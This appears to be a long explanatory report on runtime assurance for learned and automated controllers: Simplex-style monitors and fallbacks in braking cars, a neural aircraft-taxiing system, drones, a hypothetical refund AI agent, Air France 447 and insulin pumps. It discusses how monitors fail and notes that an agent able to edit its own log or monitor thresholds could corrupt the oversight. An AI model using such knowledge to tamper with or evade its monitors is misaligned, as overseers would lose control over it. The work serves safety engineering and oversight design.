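A braking car shows what this means in practice. Suppose the simple controller can only brake. At speed $v$, with braking deceleration $b$ and a delay $t$ between the first sign of danger and the moment the brakes act, the car needs

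$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

metres to stop.

| Speed | Delay | Deceleration | Travelled during the delay | Braking distance | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 10 m | 40 m | 50 m |
| 20 m/s | 2 s | 5 m/s² | 40 m | 40 m | 80 m |
| 20 m/s | 0.5 s | 2.5 m/s² (slippery road) | 10 m | 80 m | 90 m |

The switching process must start at least 50 metres from the obstacle if the delay is half a second, and at least 80 metres away if the delay is two seconds. If the slower monitor starts to react at 60 metres, the car has only 20 metres left when the brakes act, and it hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s (51 km/h) even though the alarm was correct. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (SparkLab and several universities, 2026), a framework for robots and other physical AI systems, therefore requires that detection and response together take less time than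 the hazard needs to become unrecoverable.

On the slippery road, a switching rule based on dry roads would start the process at 50 metres, and the car would again hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s. The monitor is fast enough here, but the fallback no longer performs as it did when engineers verified it, so drift can undermine the simple controller as well as the complex one. Phan and colleagues leave machines that deviate from their models to future work, and they assume that both controllers can observe the machine's full state. If a distance sensor read 90 metres when the obstacle was 45 metres away, the rule would trigger the switch too late even on a dry road.

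Braking is not always safe either. The 2026 framework gives the examples of a robot that is balancing, carrying a person or holding something hot. The fallback for such a robot might have to put down a load or find stable support before stopping, so the decision module has to leave enough time for that.

### Taxiing an aircraft with a neural network

Engineers at Collins Aerospace applied the design to a neural network that guides a taxiing aircraft. Boeing's TaxiNet is one such network. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes how TaxiNet uses a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. A handwritten controller converts these estimates into a steering angle. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

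Collins worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota under Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three monitors that estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline without the network:

- The GPS monitor, which the system prefers, adds up velocity measurements from satellite navigation.
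- The computer vision monitor finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. The system uses it if GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and also to correct the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations from the last good position, and takes over when neither of the others is available.

A selector continually chooses the monitor with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt, based on the aircraft's current position and where it would stop if it braked, as in the car example. The developers generated both components from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness.

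The slow command exists because an aircraft that stops on a runway is itself a hazard. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter and gives the network time to improve its estimate. At slow speed the network has less authority but still steers. It loses control of the aircraft's movement only in a halt, when the fallback is a safe stop rather than a simpler steering program.

The team deliberately used poorly trained networks for the tests. It trained one only on morning images and ran it at 16:00, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The change in light was a small, artificial case of input drift. In both tests, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer does not report the number of runs, the error distances or the number of unnecessary stops, so the tests show that the mechanism can work but not how reliably.

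The system also had a fourth monitor, which checked whether the camera images resembled the training data. It was the only monitor that looked for input drift, and Cofer assigns it to recovery from a slow or halt command rather than to triggering one. This seems sensible, because the position monitors can react quickly to danger without knowing its cause, and the return to normal speed can wait for evidence that the images resemble the training data again.

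Cofer asks whether engineers can make the monitors and the backup simpler to verify than the network. If they can, why does the aircraft need the network? One possible answer is that the monitors have an easier task. They only have to establish that the aircraft will stay on the runway, which is far wider than the 1.5-metre band that the network has to keep to. The monitors may not be fully independent of the network, however, because the computer vision monitor also relies on images. Glare could cause errors in both at once, and a wrong visual estimate could then corrupt the GPS position.

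### Flight tests since 2020

The taxiing system followed an industry standard for limiting the behaviour of drones that run complex software. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes work on the standard's second revision. Experiments have since moved from the ground to the air.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) presents a collision-avoidance system closer to Sha's original design. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each produce an avoidance plan. The software predicts the aircraft's path under both plans, compares each path with the other aircraft's, and selects a plan. The demonstrations included a moving storm and a deliberately defective network. In a separate analysis, Cofer and two colleagues found that Boeing's collision-avoidance network failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Someone had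 to ask about that particular situation to discover the fault, whereas software that predicts paths can reject a bad plan that no one foresaw.

At NASA, Ancel et al. (2024) tested small drones with a monitor that ran independently of an autopilot without safety certification. The response to a hazard could be automatic or come from a pilot. Shield AI (2025), a defence company, reports that in June 2025 its ground-collision system gave correct "Pull Up" alerts on a Cessna 170 when it detected a simulated terrain conflict. This tested the alarm rather than a transfer of control, because an alert leaves the pilot to decide what to do. In August, the company flew the system on a remote-controlled aircraft together with Hivemind, its autonomous mission software.

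Other recent work concerns certification. *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* (Warwick) reports that Boeing has demonstrated machine-learning taxi and runway safety systems in a project with the European aviation regulator. For the US regulator, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) addresses a system at level A, the strictest level for aviation software.

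### Giving control back

In the original Simplex design, according to Phan and colleagues, the complex controller stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it by hand. Their Neural Simplex Architecture adds reverse switching, in which the decision module automatically returns control to the complex controller.

The system can switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers if the complex one regains control as soon as the condition for removing it no longer holds. In one simulation, a rover drives towards a target among obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, it switches from its neural controller to the simple one about 0.41 metres from an obstacle. The simple controller brakes, turns the rover and drives it away. If control returned at the same threshold, the neural controller would take over again almost immediately and might steer straight back towards the obstacle.

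Phan and colleagues prevent this with a stricter threshold for returning control to the network. The network regains control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.40 metres guarantee that no new handover will be needed for four time steps, or 0.4 seconds. In their simulation of an artificial pancreas, the decision module instead predicts what the network would do over the next ten time steps and returns control only if none of its actions would trigger another handover.

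Unlike the distance threshold, the prediction tests the network. Once the simple controller has driven the rover away, the greater distance shows that the simple controller works, but not that the network has improved. The architecture therefore also retrains the network while it is in shadow mode. At each step, software simulates what would have happened if the rover had followed the network's command, and penalises commands that would have taken the rover out of the recoverable region.

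Among 10,000 rover runs, 456 included a handover. The researchers then tested the network without the safety system from 1,000 starting points, before and after retraining. Runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to 8, and runs in which it reached the target rose from 865 to 970. But after the first 20,000 of about 71,000 updates, runs with neither outcome had increased from 35 to 49, so a network restored to control at that point would have been safer but more hesitant than before retraining. The obstacles also stayed in the same places throughout, so these results don't show how the network would handle a new environment.

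The pancreas simulation began with a deliberately undertrained network. The researchers note that a network can perform this badly when a real patient differs from the patient model used in training, which is a form of drift. The simple controller can only turn off the insulin pump and can't remove insulin that the patient has already received, so it has to take over early. A handover occurred in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. The network was retrained and tested on the same mathematical model, so the retraining didn't have to account for differences between the model and a real patient.

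A log of shadow outputs isn't enough for this kind of retraining, because it doesn't show what would have happened if the system had acted on them. The rover's software can simulate the next tenth of a second, but the clothes shop has no comparable model of how a customer would react to a refusal. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) favours training on the actions that the simple controller actually took, since this requires no simulation. Phan and colleagues never retrain on those actions. In an earlier experiment with a pendulum, their networks failed in all 1,000 test runs when training replaced each dangerous action with the simple controller's safe one, and in none when it kept the dangerous action and penalised it. The 2022 design also reuses the network's original training examples, which may make such failures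 less likely.

Separate thresholds for demotion and restoration would help the refund agent too. Suppose the shop demotes it on any day when more than 8% of claims have an unfamiliar document, restores it on any other day, and the true share settles at 8%. About half the days would exceed 8% by chance, so the agent's authority would change roughly every second day. If restoration required a share of 5.5% or less, such a day would occur by chance less than once in 400 days.

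A minimum waiting time also prevents oscillation. A wait of 14 days, for example, limits the shop to 26 restorations a year. But each restoration might return authority over claims the agent still can't handle, so it would be safer to require the share to stay low for 14 consecutive days. If the shop has decided to sell phones permanently, the share may never fall, and restoration then has to depend on a new test of the agent.

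### When the monitor itself fails

The 2026 framework lists five things that operators should specify for each condition they monitor. The right-hand column applies them to the refund agent.

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| The assumption or constraint | New claims resemble the 5,000 test claims |
| The signal and how often it updates | Share of claims with unfamiliar documents, updated after every claim |
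| The threshold or decision rule | The CUSUM total reaches 11.5 |
| The response and its deadline | Revoke access to the payment system before the next payment |
| Who confirms or resolves the event | The head of the claims department |

The deadline is easy to omit for office software because nothing crashes if the response is late. But without one, an alarm sent on Friday evening might go unread until Monday while the agent decides at least 2,000 more claims.

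*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also warns that monitors can miss some conditions, use outdated information or wrong thresholds, stop running, or produce more alerts than people can handle. Operators should therefore decide in advance what happens when a monitor fails. If the refund monitor is silent, it could be because no drift has occurred or because the monitor has crashed. The shop can have the monitor send a regular signal and make the switch treat a missing signal as an alarm. Every monitor outage then demotes the agent, which is a heavy burden for only three clerks. Alternatively, the shop can let the agent continue for a limited time under a low payout cap. A car moving at 20 m/s does not have time for this, and the framework requires essential protection on the machine itself to keep working when a central monitor or remote service fails.

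Sha adds that faults in the complex component must not be able to corrupt the simple component or the software that switches between them. An AI agent therefore shouldn't have permission to edit the log or the monitor's threshold and baseline.

### When the fallback is a person

Simplex depends on a simple controller that engineers can verify, and many office, medical and legal tasks have none. Nobody can write a short, provably correct program that decides whether a customer is telling the truth, whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour or whether a contract clause protects a client. The fallback is then a person, but Sha counts human operators among the components that nobody can verify. One of his examples is a patient who controls a pump for potentially lethal painkillers. The system has to stay safe whatever the patient does, so it can't rely on the patient as its safe fallback.

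Part of the guarantee still holds for narrower properties. A daily cap on refunds works no matter who makes the decisions, though it can't ensure that the right customers get the money. In legal work, a program could block every filing until a lawyer approves it, but waiting for approval could mean missing a deadline, which can do as much damage as a bad filing.

People can be a good fallback in favourable conditions. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes planned flight tests in which a neural network flies an aircraft in formation with another. A human safety pilot watches throughout and can take control at any time. The flights take place in daylight and follow plans the team has already simulated. If conditions differ from those the team foresaw, the pilots of both aircraft take over and end the test. This is closer to demotion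 for input drift than the taxiing experiment is, though here people also do much of the monitoring.

Few offices can keep a person so well prepared. According to the 2026 framework, a takeover button offers little protection if the operator lacks information, training or time. The framework recommends a handover that tells the person the current state, the hazard, the task in progress, the available actions and the time left. The refund clerks would need to know which claims the agent had already paid and why the switch had removed its authority. Three clerks would also be too few for the work. The switch might revoke the agent's access within a second, but the backlog would grow so fast that a customer whose claim arrived a week later would wait about 17 days for a decision.

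## Air France 447: advice that stayed on screen after the autopilot disconnected

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had briefly blocked the probes that measure the Airbus A330's speed, and the autopilot disconnected because its speed readings no longer agreed. Two copilots had to take over because the captain was resting. The aircraft left its flight envelope (the range of speeds, heights and angles at which it can fly safely) less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, according to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's air accident investigation agency.

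The copilots took over the steering, but the computers that had been steering continued to show advice on the flight director, a display that shows a pilot how to steer. The advice disappeared and came back several times, and when the aircraft began to stall, the advice was to climb.

### How the autopilot lost its authority

An A330 measures airspeed with three forward-facing tubes called Pitot probes. At high altitude, ice crystals can collect inside a probe faster than its heater clears them. The measured pressure then drops, as if the aircraft had slowed down. In an example from the BEA, a correct reading of 272 knots (about 500 km/h) falls to 97 knots. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

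Two sets of computers check these speeds. The flight management computers, which run the autopilot, the flight director and the autothrust (automatic engine control), compare each source of air data with the other two and reject any that deviates too far. If they reject two, they can no longer run any of these functions. The flight control computers, which move the control surfaces in response to the pilot's stick, normally use the median of the three speeds. If one deviates too far, they average the other two, and if those disagree as well, they reject both. They also react if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in a second, which lets them detect ice in several probes at once.

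Neither check uses a baseline of past flights. Both look for disagreement or sudden change, so they can react within seconds.

At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust, and the flight controls switched from "normal law" to "alternate law". In normal law, the computers prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. A stall occurs when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Alternate law has no such protection, so the crew took over an aircraft that was easier to stall. It also responded unfamiliarly when the pilot banked, because sideways movements of the stick acted directly on the control surfaces instead of setting a rate of roll. In the clothes shop, this would be like lifting the daily payout cap just as the clerks take over from the agent.

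### The first minute

The copilot in the right-hand seat, who was the pilot flying, said at once that he had the controls. Within two seconds the aircraft had rolled about eight degrees to the right. He corrected the roll with large movements and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed.

The ice had also distorted the altitude reading, so the pilot's display showed an apparent loss of about 300 feet. He may have pulled back to regain it. The BEA finds his first reaction fairly easy to understand but has no firm explanation for why he kept pulling.

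The left-hand speed display was correct again after 29 seconds. By then the aircraft had lost about 50 knots. At 02:10:51 the stall warning began sounding continuously, and the pilot flying applied full power and kept raising the nose. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet, then began to fall. When the captain returned at about 02:11:42, it was descending at roughly 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up. It hit the sea at 02:14:28.

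In a simulation without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft gradually rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. The missing speed readings were therefore not an immediate danger in themselves, and the crew had time to deal with them if someone kept the aircraft roughly level.

### What the flight director showed

The flight director is two green bars on each pilot's main display. The horizontal bar shows whether to raise or lower the nose, and the vertical bar shows which way to bank. When the two form a centred cross, the aircraft is on the path the computers have calculated. The bars show the orders the autopilot would carry out, so a pilot flying by hand sees those orders as advice.

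If the speeds stop agreeing, the bars disappear, but the flight director remains switched on. Once at least two air-data sources have been valid again for about a second, and the other necessary inputs are available, the bars return and resume giving advice without the crew's approval. The autopilot and autothrust, which control the aircraft, stay off until the crew presses a button.

The bars also had different targets when they returned. Before the disconnection, they were set to hold the cruise altitude. The table shows the later periods in the BEA's reconstruction.

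| Time | Goal of the horizontal bar | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:17 to 02:10:21 | Return to cruise altitude | The aircraft was climbing with its nose high |
| 02:10:26 to 02:10:36 | Climb at 6,000 feet a minute | The other copilot was asking for a descent |
| 02:10:42 to 02:10:43 | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute | The aircraft was still climbing |
| 02:10:47 to 02:11:40 | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute | The continuous stall warning began at 02:10:51 |
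| 02:12:52 to 02:12:58 | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute | The aircraft was stalled and falling |

The aircraft was already climbing at 6,000 feet a minute at 02:10:23, three seconds before that rate became the flight director's target. Apparently the computers had set the target to match the pilot's accidental climb. A pilot who centred the bars would then have continued his own mistake, while the display seemed to confirm that he was flying correctly.

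The flight director bars came back once airspeed readings agreed, but readings that agree can still be wrong. At 02:10:26 the left-hand and standby speeds were both still wrong, so any two of the three readings that agreed included at least one wrong one. From 02:10:47 the left and right probes were both working properly, but the advice was still dangerous because the aircraft was now slow and high, and only lowering the nose would have saved it.

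Investigators had to calculate all this because the flight recorder did not store the position of the bars or the speed on the right-hand display. They combined recorded flight data with data from the flight management computers and maintenance messages the aircraft had transmitted. For two early periods, 02:10:17 to 02:10:21 and 02:10:26 to 02:10:36, they could establish only the maximum position of the horizontal bar. The BEA recommended that regulators make recording the bars mandatory. Operators who leave a demoted system's advice visible have the same reason to log it.

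### How far the pilot followed it

The flight director may explain why the climb continued, but it can't explain the first pull on the stick, because much of that pull happened while the bars were absent, from 02:10:08 to 02:10:17. When the bars returned at 02:10:26, they first indicated nose-down, and the pilot's inputs were consistent with that. They then indicated nose-up, and he didn't lower the nose enough to do what his colleague was asking. After the stall warning began, he kept the aircraft's pitch close to what the bar indicated, on average slightly above it.

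The BEA concludes that the pilot probably tried to follow the bar without realising that its target had changed, but in its recommendations it says it isn't certain the crew followed these orders. AIN's headline, *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands*, goes further than this evidence. The pilot may also have remembered a pitch of 12.5 degrees from the procedure for a stall warning just after take-off, which was close to what the bars could have indicated. One accident isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but experiments with clinicians have directly tested whether people follow wrong advice.

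The bars may have been more persuasive because they had disappeared and come back. If advice vanishes whenever the data are bad, a pilot can reasonably assume that when it returns, both the data and the advice are good. The pilot could have discovered that the goal had changed only by reading a small label at the top of a busy display while struggling to control the aircraft.

### Requiring the crew to switch the advice back on

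The emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed already required crews to switch off the flight director, along with the autopilot and autothrust, but neither copilot called for the procedure. Crews had rarely used it in 17 similar events that the BEA compared, and some saw no point in it because they already knew that their speeds were wrong. This safeguard worked only if the crew identified the fault and connected it with the right procedure, but the flight director could display misleading advice even if they did neither.

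Recommendation FRAN-2012-047 asked the European regulator, EASA, to require a review of how the bars return, including when the crew should have to re-engage them. The BEA argued that manual re-engagement would match how the autopilot works and would prompt the crew to check the goal and whether the commands made sense. A frightened pilot might still press the button by reflex. The next recommendation, FRAN-2012-048, addresses that risk better because it asks for a review aimed at making the bars disappear or give appropriate orders whenever the stall warning sounds.

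EASA's *Annual Safety Recommendations Review 2014* (2015) reports that the agency launched a review of flight director logic and its consistency with autopilot engagement. The review led to design improvements on some aircraft, and that work was still under way at the time.

EASA had already told crews in December 2010 not to reconnect the autopilot until the speeds had been consistent with flight for 30 seconds, because the aircraft might otherwise pitch sharply. The flight director bars could reappear after only about one second of such speeds. Phan and colleagues' rover had a stricter threshold for returning control than for withdrawing it, and EASA's instruction added a similar margin for the autopilot. Advice may need a margin too, since a person can act on it immediately.

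### A demotion without a stated reason

The flight control computers had detected the sudden fall in measured speed, but the crew received no message about it. The fault screen instead listed the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and autothrust and the change of control law. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have made the pilots fear that they were flying too fast.

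Both copilots noticed within about 11 seconds that something was wrong with the speeds, but they had no explanation that connected this with everything else on the screen. The messages changed quickly, and one copilot read them out in a disorganised way while the aircraft climbed. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the continuous stall warning. The BEA thinks the crew may have believed there were several separate failures when there was only one.

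The other copilot then switched the right-hand display to the standby source of air data, perhaps to give the pilot flying a valid speed. The switch prolonged the false reading, because the original source was about to recover while the standby probe was still blocked.

The change of control law caused similar confusion. The other copilot read it out, but the pilot flying may not have understood that the protection against stalling was gone. If he believed the aircraft couldn't stall, he had a reason to dismiss the stall warning as false. Under recommendation FRAN-2012-049, EASA would study a dedicated warning for when a check of this kind detects a fault.

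### The warning that stopped during the stall

The stall warning had a different flaw. It depends on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and the sensors that measure this angle need enough airflow to work. To prevent false warnings, the computers treat the sensors' readings as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots.

In the stall, the measured speeds fell below the limit at which the system treated the angle of attack as valid. The stall warning stopped after 54 seconds, with the angle of attack above 40 degrees. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the measured speed rose, the angle became valid again and the warning restarted. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. To someone in the cockpit, lowering the nose seemed to cause the stall and raising it seemed to end it, although lowering it was the correct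 action.

The interruptions in the stall warning probably didn't decide the outcome. The BEA thinks recovery was no longer possible by the time the captain returned, at about the moment the warning first stopped. But the interruptions made it harder for him to work out what was happening. In recommendation FRAN-2012-051, the BEA asked for a review of how the warning works at very low measured speeds.

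A drift monitor could fail in the same way if it discarded inputs it couldn't read. Suppose the clothes shop starts receiving a type of document that crashes its attachment classifier. If the monitor leaves those claims out of its count, the share of unfamiliar documents appears normal just as the problem becomes serious. The monitor should either report that it can't assess those claims or count them as unfamiliar.

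### Training, surprise and the crew

The BEA gives the flight director's green bars less weight than the crew's handling of the aircraft and their failure to recognise the stall, both of which it traces partly to training.

All three pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous year. The simulated scenario was familiar and produced no fault messages, whereas the real event produced many. The copilots had no high-altitude practice in this procedure or in manual flying. Their stall exercises were at about 10,000 feet, and they expected the warning and had a response ready. In cruise, an increase of only about 1.5 degrees in angle of attack triggers the warning, and the engines don't have enough spare power to fly the aircraft out of a stall with its nose up.

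Surprise made it harder for the crew to use what they did know. The BEA considers the initial shock normal for any crew after hours of uneventful cruise, at night and in turbulence. Crews in similar events had also doubted brief stall warnings. But the other known incidents had apparently ended without a large departure from the flight path, so a different crew might well have changed the outcome.

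Cooperation between the copilots broke down too. The captain had left without formally naming his deputy in front of both. He had implicitly chosen the pilot flying, who had less than half his colleague's flying experience. Neither copilot explained clearly what he was trying to do, and on an A330 one pilot can't easily see how the other is moving the stick.

Airbus, Air France and the regulators knew before the accident that the probes could ice over, and were working on replacements. They considered the remaining risk acceptable partly because a written procedure existed, although crews were repeatedly failing to use it and no one had established that it worked in practice.

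### A sensor fault, and a conventional autopilot

The case differs from demotion for input drift in two ways. First, the autopilot had not learned its behaviour from data, so there were no training cases for the flight to differ from. Second, the aircraft's true speed was normal when the trouble began and only the measurement was wrong, as when the courier's new date format reaches the refund agent as blank fields.

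The probes' own problem was closer to drift, because they had passed their certification tests but then flew in icing conditions the tests didn't cover. Most reported cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise had occurred outside the icing conditions used for certification, which the BEA found didn't represent actual conditions at high altitude. The remedy was still to replace the probes.

### A timed handover in cars

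The handover on flight 447 was immediate, whereas rules for automated cars aim to give the driver some notice. *UN Regulation No. 157*, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself on a motorway. When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a transition demand and keeps driving while the driver prepares. If the driver doesn't respond in time, the car carries out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop.

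The original regulation took effect in January 2021 and covered speeds up to 60 km/h, according to *UN R157* in the GlobalAutoRegs database of vehicle rules. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and, according to GlobalAutoRegs, added provisions on lane changes and minimum-risk manoeuvres.

How much notice a person needs depends on whether taking over means holding the controls or understanding the situation. The pilot flying took the stick almost at once, but 11 seconds passed before the crew mentioned the speeds, and they never identified the stall. A driver who needed 11 seconds to understand the situation would travel about 180 metres at 60 km/h and 400 metres at 130 km/h. A test that stopped timing when the driver gripped the wheel would miss most of that delay.

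The UNECE regulation also limits distraction by requiring on-board displays that the driver is using for other activities to switch off automatically as soon as the transition demand begins. A film is clearly a distraction, but steering advice is harder to classify because it helps the driver when it is correct.

A timed handover works only if the system can still act safely during the countdown. The A330's autopilot had lost the speed readings it relied on, so it couldn't have carried on as before. A simpler program might have been able to hold pitch and engine power steady for a minute, much as the emergency procedure asks crews to do. The simulation without pilot inputs makes this plausible, but the program would also have had to control roll and increase power, since the engines had locked at 84% when level flight needed about 95%.

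Gradual input drift usually leaves more time, so the refund agent could keep paying refunds under a low cap for a day while the shop explains the alarm to its clerks and finds extra staff. But if the courier's delivery dates suddenly went missing, the agent would have to stop paying non-delivery claims immediately.

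## Insulin pumps that drop out of automatic mode

The MiniMed 670G is an insulin pump that sets part of its wearer's dose automatically and stops doing so when its glucose readings or its own dosing look wrong. Clinics have recorded how much time their patients spent in automatic mode and how many stopped using it. The aviation cases lack comparable figures on the downsides of frequent demotion.

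People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. They need a steady background supply, called the basal rate, and extra doses, called boluses, mainly at meals. Too much insulin can cause a seizure or coma, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. In closed-loop dosing, a sensor under the skin measures glucose and software adjusts the insulin. The 670G pump, which US regulators approved in September 2016, is a hybrid because it adjusts the basal rate by itself but the wearer still has to enter meals and confirm boluses.

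According to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*, the 670G uses a proportional-integral-derivative algorithm, a standard control formula that sets the dose from the gap between measured and target glucose, how long the gap has lasted and how fast it is changing. The pump leaves automatic mode because of doubtful readings or unusual dosing, not because it is being used on a new kind of patient, and its formula was not learned from training data. The pump's case is therefore closer to that of flight 447's iced probes than to that of a refund agent handling its first phone claims.

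### When the pump leaves automatic mode

The 670G usually steps down in two stages. It first switches to Safe Basal, a constant rate based on the wearer's insulin history rather than current sensor readings. If the problem lasts 90 minutes, the pump changes to manual mode and delivers the basal rates that the wearer programmed. Medtronic's *MiniMed 670G System User Guide* lists five triggers for the first stage but doesn't explain most of them, so the middle column here is an interpretation.

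| Trigger for Safe Basal | What may be wrong | What the wearer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum dosing for 2.5 hours | The sensor reads too low, or glucose really is low | Enter a fingerstick reading |
| Maximum dosing for 4 hours | The sensor reads too high, or insulin isn't reaching the body | Enter a fingerstick reading |
| Signs that the sensor reads too low | The pump would give too little insulin | Enter a fingerstick reading |
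| A fingerstick differs from the sensor by 35% or more | One of the two is wrong | Repeat the fingerstick or recalibrate |
| No sensor reading for over 5 minutes | Interference or an overdue calibration | Nothing if the gap is brief, otherwise restore the signal or calibrate |

Some events skip the first stage and turn automatic mode off directly. Most pump alarms do this, and Medtronic's *Exiting Auto Mode* gives blocked insulin flow and high glucose as examples. The pump also exits automatic mode if the wearer leaves insulin delivery suspended for four hours or disconnects the sensor's transmitter. The wearer can also switch automatic mode off at any time.

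### One exit, step by step

If the sensor shows 120 mg/dL before lunch but a fingerstick gives 200, the pump switches to Safe Basal, changes the shield on its screen to a white outline, and displays an alert for another reading. In the guide's example, the wearer washes his hands and repeats the test. If the new reading agrees with the sensor, automatic dosing can resume.

A pupil in the middle of an exam might ignore the alert, and after 90 minutes the pump would enter manual mode. The screen still shows trend arrows, recent doses and the sensor readings that automatic mode relied on. The software still calculates a bolus if the wearer enters a meal or a fingerstick reading. But the guide describes no advice on the basal rate, which automatic mode had controlled, so this is only partly recommendation-only operation.

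Medtronic tells wearers not to adjust their treatment directly from those sensor readings and to use a fingerstick instead, even though automatic mode sets the basal rate from the same sensor. Perhaps this is because automatic mode makes small, frequent changes within limits, whereas a person might take one large bolus because of one bad reading. MiniMed's *Important safety information* has the same rule for manual mode on the newer MiniMed Flex.

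Leaving automatic mode can also remove protection against low glucose. In manual mode, the 670G can suspend insulin when glucose is low or about to become low. Automatic mode turns this feature off because it reduces insulin itself, and the feature stays off after an exit until the wearer turns it back on. Someone who sleeps through an exit therefore gets the preset rate without any automatic suspension. Wearers can't silence the exit alert, which helps if it wakes them. The crew of flight 447 similarly lost the autopilot and the stall protection together.

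To restore automatic mode, the wearer must enter a new fingerstick reading. The sensor must also be giving good values, and no bolus or temporary basal rate can be running. This is stricter than the flight director's rule, because the fingerstick is independent of the sensor that caused the doubt. If an alarm has reset the pump, the wearer must turn automatic mode on again and wait five hours. The guide links this wait to the pump's estimate of active insulin, which is insulin still working from earlier doses. Without a record of those doses, the software could easily give too much.

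### How often it happened

*10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system* counted exits from automatic mode among children who had moved from injections to the 670G. The children averaged 5.1 exits a week over three months, which may include exits the families chose. The rate fell from 8.4 a week in the first two weeks to 4.2 in the third month. At the third-month rate, even experienced families could expect more than 200 exits a year.

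*Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Carlson, Sherr and colleagues, 2022) reports that in Medtronic's trials of the 670G, the median share of time in automatic mode was 80.6% for children, 75.8% for adolescents and 88.0% for adults. Young patients at ordinary clinics often spent less time in automatic mode. Cari Berget and colleagues followed 92 patients in Colorado, with a mean age of 16, for six months. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2019) reports that their time in automatic mode fell from 65.5% in the first month to 51.2% at six months. *Evaluation of real-life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, a retrospective study of 71 children on hybrid pumps, found that this share fell from 78% at four weeks to 63% at six months.

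Duffus, Al Ta'ani and colleagues (2020) reviewed the records of 96 children and young adults and found that the median share of time spent in automatic mode was only 38.5%. At least a quarter of them weren't using it at all. Adults used it more in a US study of 276 users, described by the medical news site the limbic. People aged 26 to 49 used automatic mode 79% of the time and those aged 60 or over 85%, with no decline over a year.

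### Who gave it up, and why

In Berget's group, 28 of the 92 patients stopped using automatic mode within six months. Lal, Basina and colleagues followed 79 patients aged 9 to 61 at Stanford for *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (2019). At least 22 had stopped by three months and 26 by a year, so most of those who stopped did so in the first three months. At Boston Children's Hospital, 16 of 83 patients aged 6 to 25 stopped within months, according to Medical Xpress (2019).

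The Boston patients mainly blamed too many calibrations or the forced exits. Of the 26 Stanford patients who had stopped, 16 cited problems with the sensor, three had trouble getting supplies and three feared low glucose. The rest preferred injections or stopped because of sports. Messer, Berget and colleagues (2020), in *Real world hybrid closed-loop discontinuation*, surveyed the 28 Colorado patients, who rated the calibrations, the number of alarms and the time the system required as its worst features.

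These complaints are only partly about exits, since a request to calibrate is a nuisance even if the wearer responds in time and the pump never leaves automatic mode. The studies are therefore fairly good evidence that the work of keeping automatic mode running drove people away, but weaker evidence that the exits did. Medtronic acknowledges in *Repeated Blood Glucose (BG) Requests* that repeated requests within 45 minutes made it hard to enter or stay in automatic mode, and says it updated the transmitter's software.

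The patients who stopped using automatic mode were often those who could have benefited most from it. Messer and colleagues found that each additional percentage point of HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over recent months, was associated with 2.7 times the odds of stopping, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 6.3). Of the 28 patients who stopped, 21 also stopped wearing the sensor. They lost its low-glucose alerts and automatic suspension, which left them with a worse fallback than the manual mode Medtronic had provided. Berget suspects that wearing the sensor may be the limiting factor, in which case gentler exit rules would have kept only some of these patients.

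### Glucose control in each mode

Doctors measure diabetes control partly by time in range, the share of time glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that in Medtronic's three-month trial of the 670G, time in range rose from 60% to 67% among 30 adolescents and from 69% to 74% among 94 adults. Berget's patients improved from 50.7% to 56.9% over six months, although by then they spent only about half their time in automatic mode.

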